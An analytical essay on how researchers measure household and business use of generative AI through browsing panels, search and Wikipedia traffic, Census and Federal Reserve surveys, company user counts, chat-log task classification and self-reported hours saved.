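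The model can explain the browsing data only if ChatGPT makes online chores between 32 and 519 times as efficient. Even the lowest value of $\eta$ that the paper considers gives a factor of more than 20. By comparison, in one of the paper's most striking examples, research on a leaking faucet once took 20 to 30 minutes and now takes less than two, a factor of 10 to 15. If ChatGPT had doubled efficiency, the scaled gain would have been only about 12%, so the published range is not comparable with the gains of roughly 25% to 56% that the paper cites from workplace experiments. Schubert acknowledges that the choice of assumptions is debatable but argues that almost all of them imply very large gains. Gains this large are a reason to doubt the model or the estimates that go into it.

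If productive browsing takes as long as before, ChatGPT can't have freed up the extra leisure time by making that browsing faster. The time must have come from activities that the panel doesn't cover. People may have saved time offline, for example by making fewer calls to plumbers, or they may have watched shows on a laptop instead of a television. In *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business*, Schubert told UCLA Anderson Review that "Overall time spent online becomes more attractive." If so, part of the increase is a change in where people spend their free time, and they don't necessarily have more of it.

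The study is still useful evidence that ChatGPT changed what people did on their home computers and that they used it mostly for practical tasks. Those tasks are home production, so GDP would largely miss any gain in efficiency. But forecasters should not use 76% or 176% as the productivity gain at home.

### What time data would show if home use doubled

If Americans doubled the time they spend with chatbots at home over the next year, the time-use survey would probably show no change that a forecaster could identify. At the end of 2024, ChatGPT took up 0.4% of browsing time on the home computers in the Comscore panel. For a household that browses for two hours a day, this is 29 seconds. Doubling it would add another 29 seconds, which is less than the smallest increment in the survey's published tables, a hundredth of an hour (36 seconds).

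Use has grown since then, and phones add to it, so the true increase might be several minutes a day. But the survey would spread those minutes across cooking, homework, shopping and other activities, and many would replace searching that was already coded the same way. Time savings would be just as hard to detect. Household management, which includes paperwork and planning, took about ten minutes a day in 2025. If chatbots halved the time needed for a fifth of it, the average would fall by one minute. A change that small could easily be due to chance, since only 19% of people did any household management on the day they described.

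A browsing panel would do better because it would show more time on chatbot sites and perhaps less on search engines, although it would miss phone use unless researchers tracked phones too. It would not show whether people were getting more done. The same doubling could mean that the household in the earlier example was asking twice as many questions, or that it was asking the same number and reading longer answers.

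More capable systems could reduce the time people spend with them. Users need to ask fewer follow-up questions when a chatbot gives the right answer the first time. If an AI agent can plan and book a trip by itself, its user may spend two minutes giving instructions instead of an hour conversing with an earlier chatbot. Measured by time spent, the agent would seem less important than the chatbot.

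## Web traffic as a record of what chatbots replace

Some analysts count visits to chatbots to measure use. Others look for visits that search engines and reference sites have lost, which they interpret as displacement. One can change without the other. If someone asks ChatGPT for a quiz on French verbs, ChatGPT gains a visit, but another site loses one only if that person would otherwise have gone there.

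### Three ways to count visits

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* used Comscore's panel. A panel is especially useful because researchers can follow the same household before and after it starts using a chatbot. Comscore discards visits shorter than three seconds, ends a session after 30 minutes without activity and tries to filter out automated visits. Its data don't cover phones or workplace computers, and they show that someone opened ChatGPT but not what the person typed.

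*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses Comscore data to track household visits to ChatGPT from October 2024 to July 2025. The share of households that visited in a given month rose from 4.6% to a peak of about 7.9%. Sessions per household tripled, and about two-thirds of that growth came from new users rather than heavier use. The data are informative about growth, but even the peak share is far below the 48% adoption rate in Bick and colleagues' February 2025 survey.

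Even on a computer, researchers have to decide what counts as one use, because a single conversation can load many pages. Shi and colleagues count a new session when more than an hour passes between loads of the same conversation. A 15-minute limit would have given them 10% more sessions.

Server logs record every request to a website, including those from phones, but they don't reliably distinguish people from programs. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, attributes 35% of its page views to bots. Pew Research Center counts more than 88 billion automated views of Wikipedia in 2025. Chatbots add to this traffic when they fetch pages to answer a question. The chatbot's visit then replaces the reader's, so a site's total traffic can hold steady while fewer people read it.

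Network providers carry traffic for many websites, and they count the requests that pass through their equipment or the lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address. These counts include traffic from phones and apps. But a device can store an address and skip the next lookup, and a provider generally can't tell whether someone asked a chatbot one question or twenty.

All three methods have trouble measuring the use of chatbots inside other software. An assistant in a word processor sends its requests through the software company's servers. Programmers can also connect their own products to a model through a programming interface, and the people who use those products never open the chatbot's website.

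### Searches after people adopt a chatbot

*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,041 households in Comscore's panel that began using chatbots between December 2022 and December 2023. The researchers dated adoption from the first of three consecutive weeks of use. They compared each group of new users with households that adopted later, and left out those that never did. They also adjusted for visits to email, shopping and news sites, to account for changes in overall computer use.

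The table shows the change in weekly searches 20 or more weeks after adoption. The percentages and intervals are calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

| Type of search | Searches before | Change | Change in % | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.7 | −7.1 | −22 | −43 to −1 |
| With a question word | 3.8 | −1.3 | −33 | −58 to −9 |
| Long | 6.6 | −2.5 | −37 | −61 to −14 |
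| Name of a website only | 0.8 | −0.2 | −30 | −69 to +9 |

Padilla and colleagues provide good evidence that chatbots displaced informational searches, which ask for an answer, but only weak evidence that they spared navigational ones, such as typing "reddit" to get to Reddit. They conclude that informational searches fell and navigational ones did not, which makes sense because almost no chatbot provided links in 2023. But the estimated fall in navigational searches is 30%, nearly the same as for informational searches, and navigational searches were too rare for the researchers to distinguish a large fall from none.

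Its estimates for websites are less reliable. Page requests to sites outside the 500 most popular fell by 26%, while total requests showed no clear change. For online learning platforms, the estimated loss was 124 requests a week, though the starting average was 56. A loss that large is possible only if requests would have more than doubled without chatbots. The estimate probably reflects a few very heavy users.

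Chatbots can now search the web. Among 1,008 households that adopted ChatGPT in late 2024 or 2025, Shi and colleagues found that searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen 39% below their earlier average 20 to 30 weeks after adoption. They don't claim that ChatGPT caused the fall, because people choose when to start using it.

In Padilla and colleagues' data, searches rose for a few weeks before they fell. According to Shi and colleagues, *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) also finds a short-lived rise and suggests that chatbots can complement search. Padilla and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation for the rise in their own data. They count a household as an adopter only if it uses a chatbot three weeks in a row, which selects weeks when people were at their computers anyway.

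OpenAI created a better test on February 5, 2025, when it extended ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. ChatGPT use rose, and conventional searches did not change detectably overall, but they fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%, among households that had searched less than the median.

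That last result is doubtful. The same households added only 0.11 ChatGPT sessions a week, so each extra session would have replaced about 34 searches. Missed sessions could explain part of this ratio, since the panel captures very few conversations by people without accounts. Conversations that would have happened anyway may also have replaced more searches once ChatGPT could look things up. Even so, the ratio suggests that either the sessions or the lost searches are badly mismeasured.

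The share of households in the panel that used Google in a given month stayed near 49% throughout, but searches per household declined from March to July 2025 as chatbots displaced some of them. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search. Many of those requests may be new, so Google hasn't necessarily lost a fifth of its searches.

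### Wikipedia articles and programming questions

If chatbots displace reading, the articles they can imitate best should lose the most readers. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) tested this on popular English Wikipedia articles. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write an encyclopedia entry from each article's title alone and scored how closely it matched the real article. They then compared readership for the more similar and less similar halves of the articles in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release.

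Among articles no more than six months old, the similar ones lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the dissimilar ones, mainly because the dissimilar ones gained readers. Views of the similar articles hardly changed.

A year with more surprising news could also produce the same gap without any displacement. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and editors created these articles from mid-2021 onward, so the model had seen almost none of them. Its text was probably most similar to the articles on predictable subjects and least similar to those on surprising news. Researchers would struggle to repeat the test today because chatbots can now look up the news, so the dissimilar articles are no longer a plausible unaffected group.

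Total page views for whole language editions of Wikipedia showed little sign of an effect from ChatGPT in the first year. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared page views in twelve languages before and after ChatGPT's release and found a significant fall only in Swedish. Padilla and colleagues found no significant effect on adopters' visits to Wikipedia, but their interval runs from a fall of almost 90% to a rise of about 70%.

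The early evidence was much clearer for Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In 2024, Gordon Burtch and co-authors reported that visits and new questions fell significantly after ChatGPT's release, while activity in Reddit's communities held up. The same year, Maria del Rio-Chanona and co-authors found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months, relative to its Russian and Chinese counterparts and to mathematics forums. Users of the Russian and Chinese sites had limited access to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT was less capable at mathematics. These comparisons matter because Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT.

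Both studies cover an earlier period, when programmers were pasting error messages into a chat window instead of posting them on a forum. Many programmers have since handed whole tasks to AI agents that run inside their editing software, and they may never visit a chatbot's website. Once a forum has lost most of its questions, further displacement can also reduce the number only slightly.

### AI summaries on the results page

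Search engines have also begun to answer questions themselves. In May 2024, Google made AI-written summaries above the usual links, called AI Overviews, a standard part of search in the United States. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated how many readers Wikipedia lost as a result. They matched about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, because Google did not introduce the summaries in Germany until 2025.

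| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December 2023 – April 2024 | May – December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Anyone looking only at English Wikipedia would have blamed AI summaries for a loss of nearly 16%. More than two-thirds of that fall also occurred in German, perhaps because people read Wikipedia less in summer. Dividing one change by the other removes what the two editions share:

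$$\frac{1 - 0.157}{1 - 0.108} \approx 0.945$$

The estimated effect is therefore a fall of about 5.5%. The same calculation with French articles gives 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan translate this into roughly 100 million lost visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes using referrals as the measure. The method also assumes that nothing else affected English readers differently in those months.

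A randomized trial avoids that assumption. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to outside sites 0.38 times on average if they saw the summary and 0.61 times if the extension had hidden it, so the summaries reduced clicks by 38%. Their later write-up, *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, puts the reduction at 39.8%.

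The summaries didn't lead people to search more, so the lost clicks were a net loss to other websites. Averaged over all searches, the loss is about one visit for every ten Google searches ($0.42 \times 0.23 \approx 0.10$), not counting any visits lost to chatbots.

Pew's widely quoted comparison from July 2025 shows a bigger gap. Fortune (2025) reported that 8% of users clicked a traditional link after seeing a summary, half the rate of users who saw none. But Google chooses which searches get a summary, and may choose those where people would have clicked less anyway. The trial is better evidence because it compares searches of the same kind.

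### Wikipedia's total audience

Bots designed to look human made Wikipedia appear to gain a large number of readers in Brazil in May 2025, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Human page views had seemed to be holding up until then, but after the Wikimedia Foundation revised its bot filter and recounted, they were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

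Page views across Wikimedia's sites also fell over a longer period, from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users nearly doubled, according to a volunteer's essay in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper. These two totals don't show how much of the fall came before chatbots. The Wikimedia Foundation attributes the recent losses to social media as well as AI.

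The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) calls the fall in page views and Google referrals "a structural shift". According to The Signpost, the foundation aims to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December 2026.

Website owners' decisions can also affect traffic. PPC Land reports on research which found that news publishers lost about 23% of their visits after blocking AI companies' crawlers. Part of that loss could be the crawlers' own visits disappearing from the count, but human visits in Comscore's panel fell too. An analyst who didn't know which publishers had blocked crawlers might attribute the whole loss to readers switching to chatbots.

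### From lost visits to chatbot use

Suppose an analyst has solved all these problems and knows exactly how many visits websites have lost to chatbots. The number still doesn't reveal how much people use chatbots. The relationship is

$$L = N \times q \times d \times v$$

where $L$ is visits lost in a month, $N$ is the number of chatbot users, $q$ is the number of questions each asks, $d$ is the share of questions that replace a web search, and $v$ is the number of visits each of those searches would have produced.

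If 2 million people each ask 50 questions a month, 30% of the questions replace a search, and each search would have led to 0.3 visits, websites lose

$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 50 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 9 \text{ million}$$

visits. The analyst has to work backward from the 9 million without knowing $d$ or $v$.

Evidence on $v$ varies widely. Shi and colleagues' counts imply an average of 0.51 outside visits per Google search, and Agarwal and Sen found 0.61 for searches with the summary hidden, but Pew found that only 15% of result pages without a summary led to a click on a traditional link. These figures measure different things, and none covers only the searches that chatbots replace. Those may be quick factual questions that seldom led to a visit anyway.

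There is less evidence on $d$. Households in the study by Padilla and colleagues made 35.1 page requests to chatbots a week and 7.1 fewer searches, or about one fewer search for every five requests. The ratio per question could be several times higher, because one question can generate several requests. It could also be much lower today if people now use chatbots more for drafting, coding and conversation.

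The table shows how many chatbot questions a month would explain the same 9 million lost visits.

| Share of questions that replace a search | 0.15 visits per search | 0.3 visits per search | 0.6 visits per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 million | 300 million | 150 million |
| 30% | 200 million | 100 million | 50 million |
| 60% | 100 million | 50 million | 25 million |

The answers differ by a factor of 24. The analyst also needs $q$ to convert questions into users. If $q$ is 50 questions per person, the range is half a million to 12 million people. If $q$ could be anywhere from 20 to 100, the range widens to 250,000 to 30 million.

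Changes in web traffic are no more reliable as a measure of changes in chatbot use, because $d$ and $v$ also change over time. If AI summaries cut the visits per search from 0.61 to 0.38, each search that moves to a chatbot takes 38% fewer visits away from websites than before. Chatbot use could then grow by 60% without increasing the visits lost to chatbots. And if people mostly add questions they would never have typed into Google, use grows while $d$ falls.

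Strictly, the analyst should also subtract the visits that chatbots send back to websites. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside visit, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Yet their totals imply 0.41 outside visits per ChatGPT session and 0.51 per Google search, a much smaller gap. Either the ChatGPT sessions that led to outside visits averaged more than seven each, or the panel failed to record many of the conversations that produced those visits. If the first is true, chatbots send websites more visits than the 5.4% suggests, though one session may replace several searches.

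### What lost visits can still show

Traffic data are more useful for identifying which activities chatbots replace than for measuring how much people use chatbots. Comparisons within a site, or between similar sites, remove many confounders. If programming questions fall much faster than mathematics questions on forums with the same owner and the same bot filter, neither the filter nor a general drift to social media is likely to explain the difference. A few years of earlier data must show that the two series used to move together, and one of them must be largely unaffected by AI, a condition that is getting harder to meet.

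The studies are reasonably consistent about which kinds of task chatbots replace. People typed fewer questions into search engines and posted fewer programming problems on forums, while discussion on Reddit held up. Shi and colleagues estimate that after ChatGPT's search feature became available without an account, visits from search engines to online tools, such as Microsoft Math Solver, fell by about 46%, and visits to brands' sites by 27%. Both estimates are only marginally significant and shrink under another statistical method. They found no detectable change for social media, where people go to watch videos or join discussions.

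Chatbot outages could be a cleaner test. If searches for error messages jump within minutes of ChatGPT going down and drop back when it returns, seasonal patterns or gradual changes in Google's results could not easily explain both changes. The size of the jump would also give a rough value for $d$, at least for tasks that can't wait and users who don't switch to another chatbot.

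## Surveys and chat logs that count AI use

Surveys and company records count AI users directly, so analysts don't have to infer use from falling visits to other websites. But the counts differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three careful US surveys from late 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
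| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | About 20,000 businesses per round | The business used AI in the past two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 adults | The person uses generative AI for their job | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | 1,032 executives | The firm uses any of seven kinds of AI, including robotics | 78% of the workforce |

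The Atlanta Fed's 78% is the share of the workforce employed at firms that have adopted AI, whether or not those workers use it. A company with 10,000 employees, of whom 3,000 use a chatbot, would add one firm to the Census count, 3,000 people to the count of workers who use AI, and 10,000 people to the Atlanta Fed's count.

### Counting firms and counting jobs

A firm-weighted rate treats every business equally, while an employment-weighted rate gives each business a weight in proportion to its staff. If $a_k$ is the adoption rate in size class $k$, and $f_k$ and $e_k$ are that class's shares of all firms and all jobs, the two rates are

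$$\sum_k f_k a_k \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_k e_k a_k$$

In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56.2% of workers. If all of them used AI and no smaller firm did, the firm-weighted adoption rate would be 0.9% and the employment-weighted rate would be 56.2%.

Real differences between large and small firms are less extreme. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages Census adoption rates over six survey rounds up to early October 2026. The next table combines these rates with Allen's size shares. The rate for the smallest class is the simple average of the rates for four narrower classes.

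| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The rate for these firms is 23% when weighted by firm and 34% when weighted by employment. Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, made the same comparison using responses to the Census survey from around the end of 2025 and got 18% and 32%.

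Weighting therefore explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census Bureau's 18% and the Atlanta Fed's 78%. Differences in sampling and in the unit each survey counts can't explain most of this gap either, though Allen considers them the most likely main cause of the disagreement. Large firms make up a far greater share of the Atlanta Fed's sample than of the economy, but if the firms in that sample had adopted AI at the October 2026 Census rates for their size, about 30% would have been users. Without any weighting, 69.4% of them had reported using AI almost a year earlier.

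Executives and Census respondents at firms of similar size must therefore be giving different answers. One reason is that the Atlanta Fed counts a firm as an adopter if it uses robots or machine-learning software. Counting only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, lowers its figure from 78% to 54%. Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use, while about a tenth of Census respondents said they did not know whether their business used it. Allen adds that Census respondents may still be thinking only of substantial uses, because the survey used to ask a narrower question.

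The survey of workers also conflicts with the Census data. Bonney and colleagues found that employees used AI for work tasks in 23% of firms, which employed 41% of the workforce. In the worker survey, 41% of workers said they personally used generative AI. Both figures could be right only if almost everyone at those firms used AI and almost nobody elsewhere did. The surveys don't cover exactly the same workers, but it seems more likely that Census respondents don't know about some of their employees' AI use, or that the worker survey overstates it.

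### A broader question in November 2025

When the Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI in September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it in the previous two weeks (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) explains that the Bureau did not want to count simple tasks such as drafting emails. A factory that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could therefore truthfully answer no.

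The AI adoption rate among firms reached about 10% by late 2025, and some economists concluded that AI was spreading slowly. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart based on the Census data, which showed that the rate for large firms, those with at least 250 employees, fell from about 14% in July to 12% in August.

On November 17, 2025, the Bureau replaced "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions" in its question about AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) describes the resulting jump in the national rate, from about 10% to 17%. Most of the increase came from the new wording, which let businesses report using AI in marketing, administration or finance. A government shutdown interrupted the series that autumn, so the jump may include some real growth. But the rate had risen by only 3.9 points in a year under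 the old question, so a month or two of growth would account for well under one point.

The new wording raised measured adoption proportionally much more in some industries than in others. Allen's figures imply a rise from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. This makes sense because a law firm that drafts a contract with AI is producing its service, while a manufacturer's office work falls outside production. Analysts therefore can't make the old series comparable by multiplying every figure by 1.7.

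### The European comparison

Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, but surveys of firms seemed to show the opposite. Economists at the St. Louis Fed, including Bick and Blandin, traced this discrepancy to differences in the survey questions. The main European survey covers 32 countries and asks firms whether they use any of eight specific AI technologies for any business purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, about 21% use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales.

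Across Europe, about five times as many firms used AI for any purpose as used it in production. In early 2025, about 7% of US firms used AI in production, compared with an EU average of about 4%. Applying the European pattern to the US figure, the economists predicted that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose. Using October's US production rate of 10%, they predicted 45.4%.

The reworded Census question found 17% adoption. The economists tried excluding US firms with fewer than 10 employees, as the European survey does, but this made little difference to the shortfall. They think it more likely that respondents overlook some uses when asked a single general question but recall them when shown a list of technologies. Two longer Census questionnaires that listed more technologies or business functions found higher adoption, which supports this explanation.

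The prediction may also be too high. Europeans chose production from a list of purposes for using AI, whereas Americans answered a single question about whether they used it. Some Americans may have said yes because their sales office used a chatbot. If so, the old rate already included some of the use that the economists were trying to add.

The economists conclude that the gap between firms and workers was "mostly illusory". Their prediction supports this better than the reworded question does, because the new wording added about 7 points, while October's figures implied it would add 35. The change shows that wording matters a great deal, but not that 34% or 45% of US firms were using AI.

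### Adoption rates in 2026

In Census data charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the national rate of AI use was 24.6% for the two weeks to October 4, 2026. That was up about 40% from 17.3% in November 2025, when the question had the same wording. Comparing it with the 10% of a year earlier, when the wording was different, would make adoption appear to have grown two and a half times.

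| Measure | Earlier rate | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| Workers using generative AI for their job | 41% (November 2025) | 45% (May 2026) |
| Adults aged 18–64 using generative AI at all | 56% (November 2025) | 62% (May 2026) |
| Employees using AI at work daily | 8% (mid-2025) | 16% (third quarter of 2026) |

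The figures for workers and adults come from Bick and colleagues' Real-Time Population Survey. The daily-use figures come from Gallup, the latest from *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). By Gallup's figures, daily use has doubled in little more than a year. Gallup also found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year.

AI adoption among firms also seems to have sped up. The Census rate rose by 2.5 points between November 2025 and early May 2026, and by almost 5 points in the next five months. Businesses had predicted the first increase fairly well. According to TechInformed, in late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

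The average time users spend with generative AI at work has stayed flat since late 2024, according to Bick and colleagues. This could mean that nobody is using it more, or that experienced users have increased their hours while newcomers, who use it less, lower the average.

The Census series broke again on October 19, 2026, when the survey began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" to comply with an executive order by President Trump. A bakery that uses ChatGPT for its menus may doubt that this counts as superintelligence. But the Bureau also added examples, such as marketing and coding, that could remind respondents of uses they would have forgotten. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses did not know whether they used AI, compared with 10% to 11% in late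 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. Anyone who bets on a survey's future adoption rate should settle in advance what happens if the question changes.

Payment records give much higher rates. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 55.9% of the payments company Ramp's more than 85,000 customers paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses the same data but describes the share as more than half of "all businesses". Firms can use AI without paying for it, so a representative sample should have fewer payers than users. Ramp's share of payers is more than twice the Census share of users, which suggests that its customers are unusually likely to use AI. McKinsey's figure of nearly nine in ten, which Benaich also cites, comes from 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, over a third of them at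 organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

### Do people admit to using AI?

Surveys also depend on honest answers. In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. The average estimate for peers was 30 percentage points higher than the average students reported for themselves. The two averages would be about the same if students were honest about themselves and judged their peers correctly.

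The researchers suspect that students are ashamed to admit using AI. Kale told KQED that students don't want their peers to think they are dishonest or unable to do the work. But KQED points out that students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI. A classmate who pastes every assignment into ChatGPT is easier to notice than one who doesn't. If students do tend to overestimate, the true under-reporting is less than 30 points.

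The bias probably differs between settings. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggested that employees might exaggerate their use because many employers now encourage it, and Imas agreed that context matters. Allen suspects that the bias at work has changed direction. When ChatGPT was new, companies worried about security and employees had reason to hide their use, but managers may now want to seem up to date. If so, surveys overstate how fast workplace adoption has grown, because some people underreported their use early on and some now exaggerate it.

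### What a company counts as a user

Companies' own records don't depend on what people admit. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* listed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In October, PPC Land reported that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

A weekly user has used the service at least once in a week, and a monthly user at least once in a month. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, 200 of them every day and 800 on one random day a month. The chatbot has 1,000 monthly users but only about 390 weekly users, because fewer than a quarter of the occasional users use it in any given week. If all 800 started using it daily, the weekly count would rise to 1,000 and the monthly count wouldn't change. Comparing OpenAI's weekly count with Google's monthly count therefore understates OpenAI's lead, since most services have many fewer weekly users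 than monthly ones.

Neither figure is an adoption rate. Companies generally see accounts or devices rather than people, so someone with separate accounts for work and home can count twice. Adding the two companies' totals would also double-count people who use both services. Comparisons over time can mislead too. Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, but OpenAI's new figure covers the whole company, so some of the increase may come from other products.

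Unlike spending and web traffic, user counts don't fall when a chatbot replaces a tutor or a search engine. But they can fall when one AI product replaces another. An employee may stop opening ChatGPT because the company's email program now suggests replies. ChatGPT then loses a user, and the employee may tell a survey that they no longer use AI. For this reason, Bick and colleagues regard their adoption rates as a lower bound.

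### What chat-log studies classify

Chat logs can show what people use AI for. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have used automated classifiers to match conversations to work tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. Bick and colleagues compared the three sets of results with their own survey.

The companies don't count the same thing. OpenAI's researchers classified single messages, using the ten messages before each one as context. Anthropic's and Microsoft's classified whole conversations. The number of chats about task $t$ is

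$$C_t = \omega_t \times a_t \times n_t$$

where $\omega_t$ is the task's share of all work, $a_t$ is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and $n_t$ is the number of chats needed each time.

Suppose 100 programmers each fix a bug and 100 clerks each write a letter, and half of each group uses a chatbot. Fixing a bug takes nine messages and writing a letter takes one. The adoption rate is 50% for both tasks, but programming makes up 90% of messages and 50% of conversations. Chat logs also omit people who don't use the product. The OpenAI and Anthropic studies left out employer accounts as well, although both companies have since released data on business use.

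The survey asks workers for their occupation and shows them the ten most important O*NET tasks for that occupation. Workers pick the tasks they do and then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. Bick and colleagues used the answers to calculate each task's share of all AI use and compared these shares across 332 tasks.

| Sources compared | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
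| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 |

Every ordinary correlation is below 0.4, even between two companies' logs. The rank correlations, which compare only the order of the tasks, are much higher. The sources agree moderately well on which tasks people use AI for more, but differ greatly on a few very large categories. A single task accounts for at least half of the total squared difference between the survey and each company's data.

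In OpenAI's data, for example, editing documents makes up 15.1% of use, compared with 0.1% in the survey. O*NET lists editing as a task only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. Many other workers edit, but O*NET includes their editing in a larger task, such as preparing a legal document. A classifier usually has no data on the user's occupation, so it puts editing by lawyers, economists and clerks in the same category.

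This makes chat logs a poor guide to which occupations use AI. Several studies of AI's effect on jobs have nevertheless used them to estimate each occupation's exposure to AI. The survey is also an imperfect standard, because it never asks most people about editing. Its largest category is directing an organization's operations, at 4.1% of AI use, and hardly anyone would describe a request to a chatbot that way. Grouping the tasks into 37 broader categories raises the survey's correlation with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to 0.54, but its correlation with Microsoft's only to 0.21. The logs are probably the better source on whether people use AI mostly to write, code or look things up.

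### Widespread but shallow

Only a survey that includes people who don't use AI can show how far it has spread within an occupation. Bick and colleagues found that in four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used generative AI, but that adoption exceeded 70% in only one out of six. Adoption exceeded 20% in about two-fifths of tasks and 70% in none. Similarly, Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of businesses that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing.

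People who do the same work differ greatly in how they use AI. The task explains only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Accounting for who the worker is raises this to 44%, and age, education, race and sex explain little of the increase. Experience with AI seems to matter too. Among current users in the same occupation, those who were already using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks, or about 9% of the 4.7 tasks that the average worker reports. This may be partly because enthusiasts start earlier. But if people carry what they learn from one task to the next, use at work could keep growing for years even if the models stopped improving.

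How much AI could help with a job does not reliably predict whether people use it there. Researchers have scored occupations by how much of their work a language model could speed up. Based on one such score, 54% of receptionists would be expected to use generative AI, but only 8% do. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules about confidential data, fixed routines and limited technical skills limit its use among clerical workers.

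The survey found that a surprisingly high 61% of construction equipment operators and 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used generative AI for their jobs. Such results may be due to chance, because the published rates include occupations with as few as 20 respondents, or to careless answers from paid online panelists. The researchers removed suspicious responses, and their estimate of ChatGPT use closely matches Pew's, which comes from a sample drawn from home addresses. The national rates are therefore more trustworthy than those for occupations with few respondents.

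The highest rate, 87%, is for computer and information research scientists, the occupation closest to AI research. That figure could also be off by several points, but adoption in the group has little room to grow. If AI takes over more of these scientists' work, the change will show up in how many tasks they hand over and how much they check, which adoption rates don't measure.

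## From hours saved at work to measured productivity

The Real-Time Population Survey, the source of the worker adoption rates above, also asks employed people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many additional hours they would have needed to complete the same work without it. Respondents choose from brackets ranging from less than one hour to more than four. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* reports the total, with nonusers counted as zero, as a share of all hours worked by employed adults aged 18 to 64.

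| Quarter | Share of work hours saved | Change over a year, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1.41% | – |
| Q1 2025 | 1.62% | – |
| Q2 2025 | 1.81% | – |
| Q3 2025 | 1.75% | – |
| Q4 2025 | 2.00% | 0.59 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.16% | 0.54 |
| Q2 2026 | 2.17% | 0.36 |

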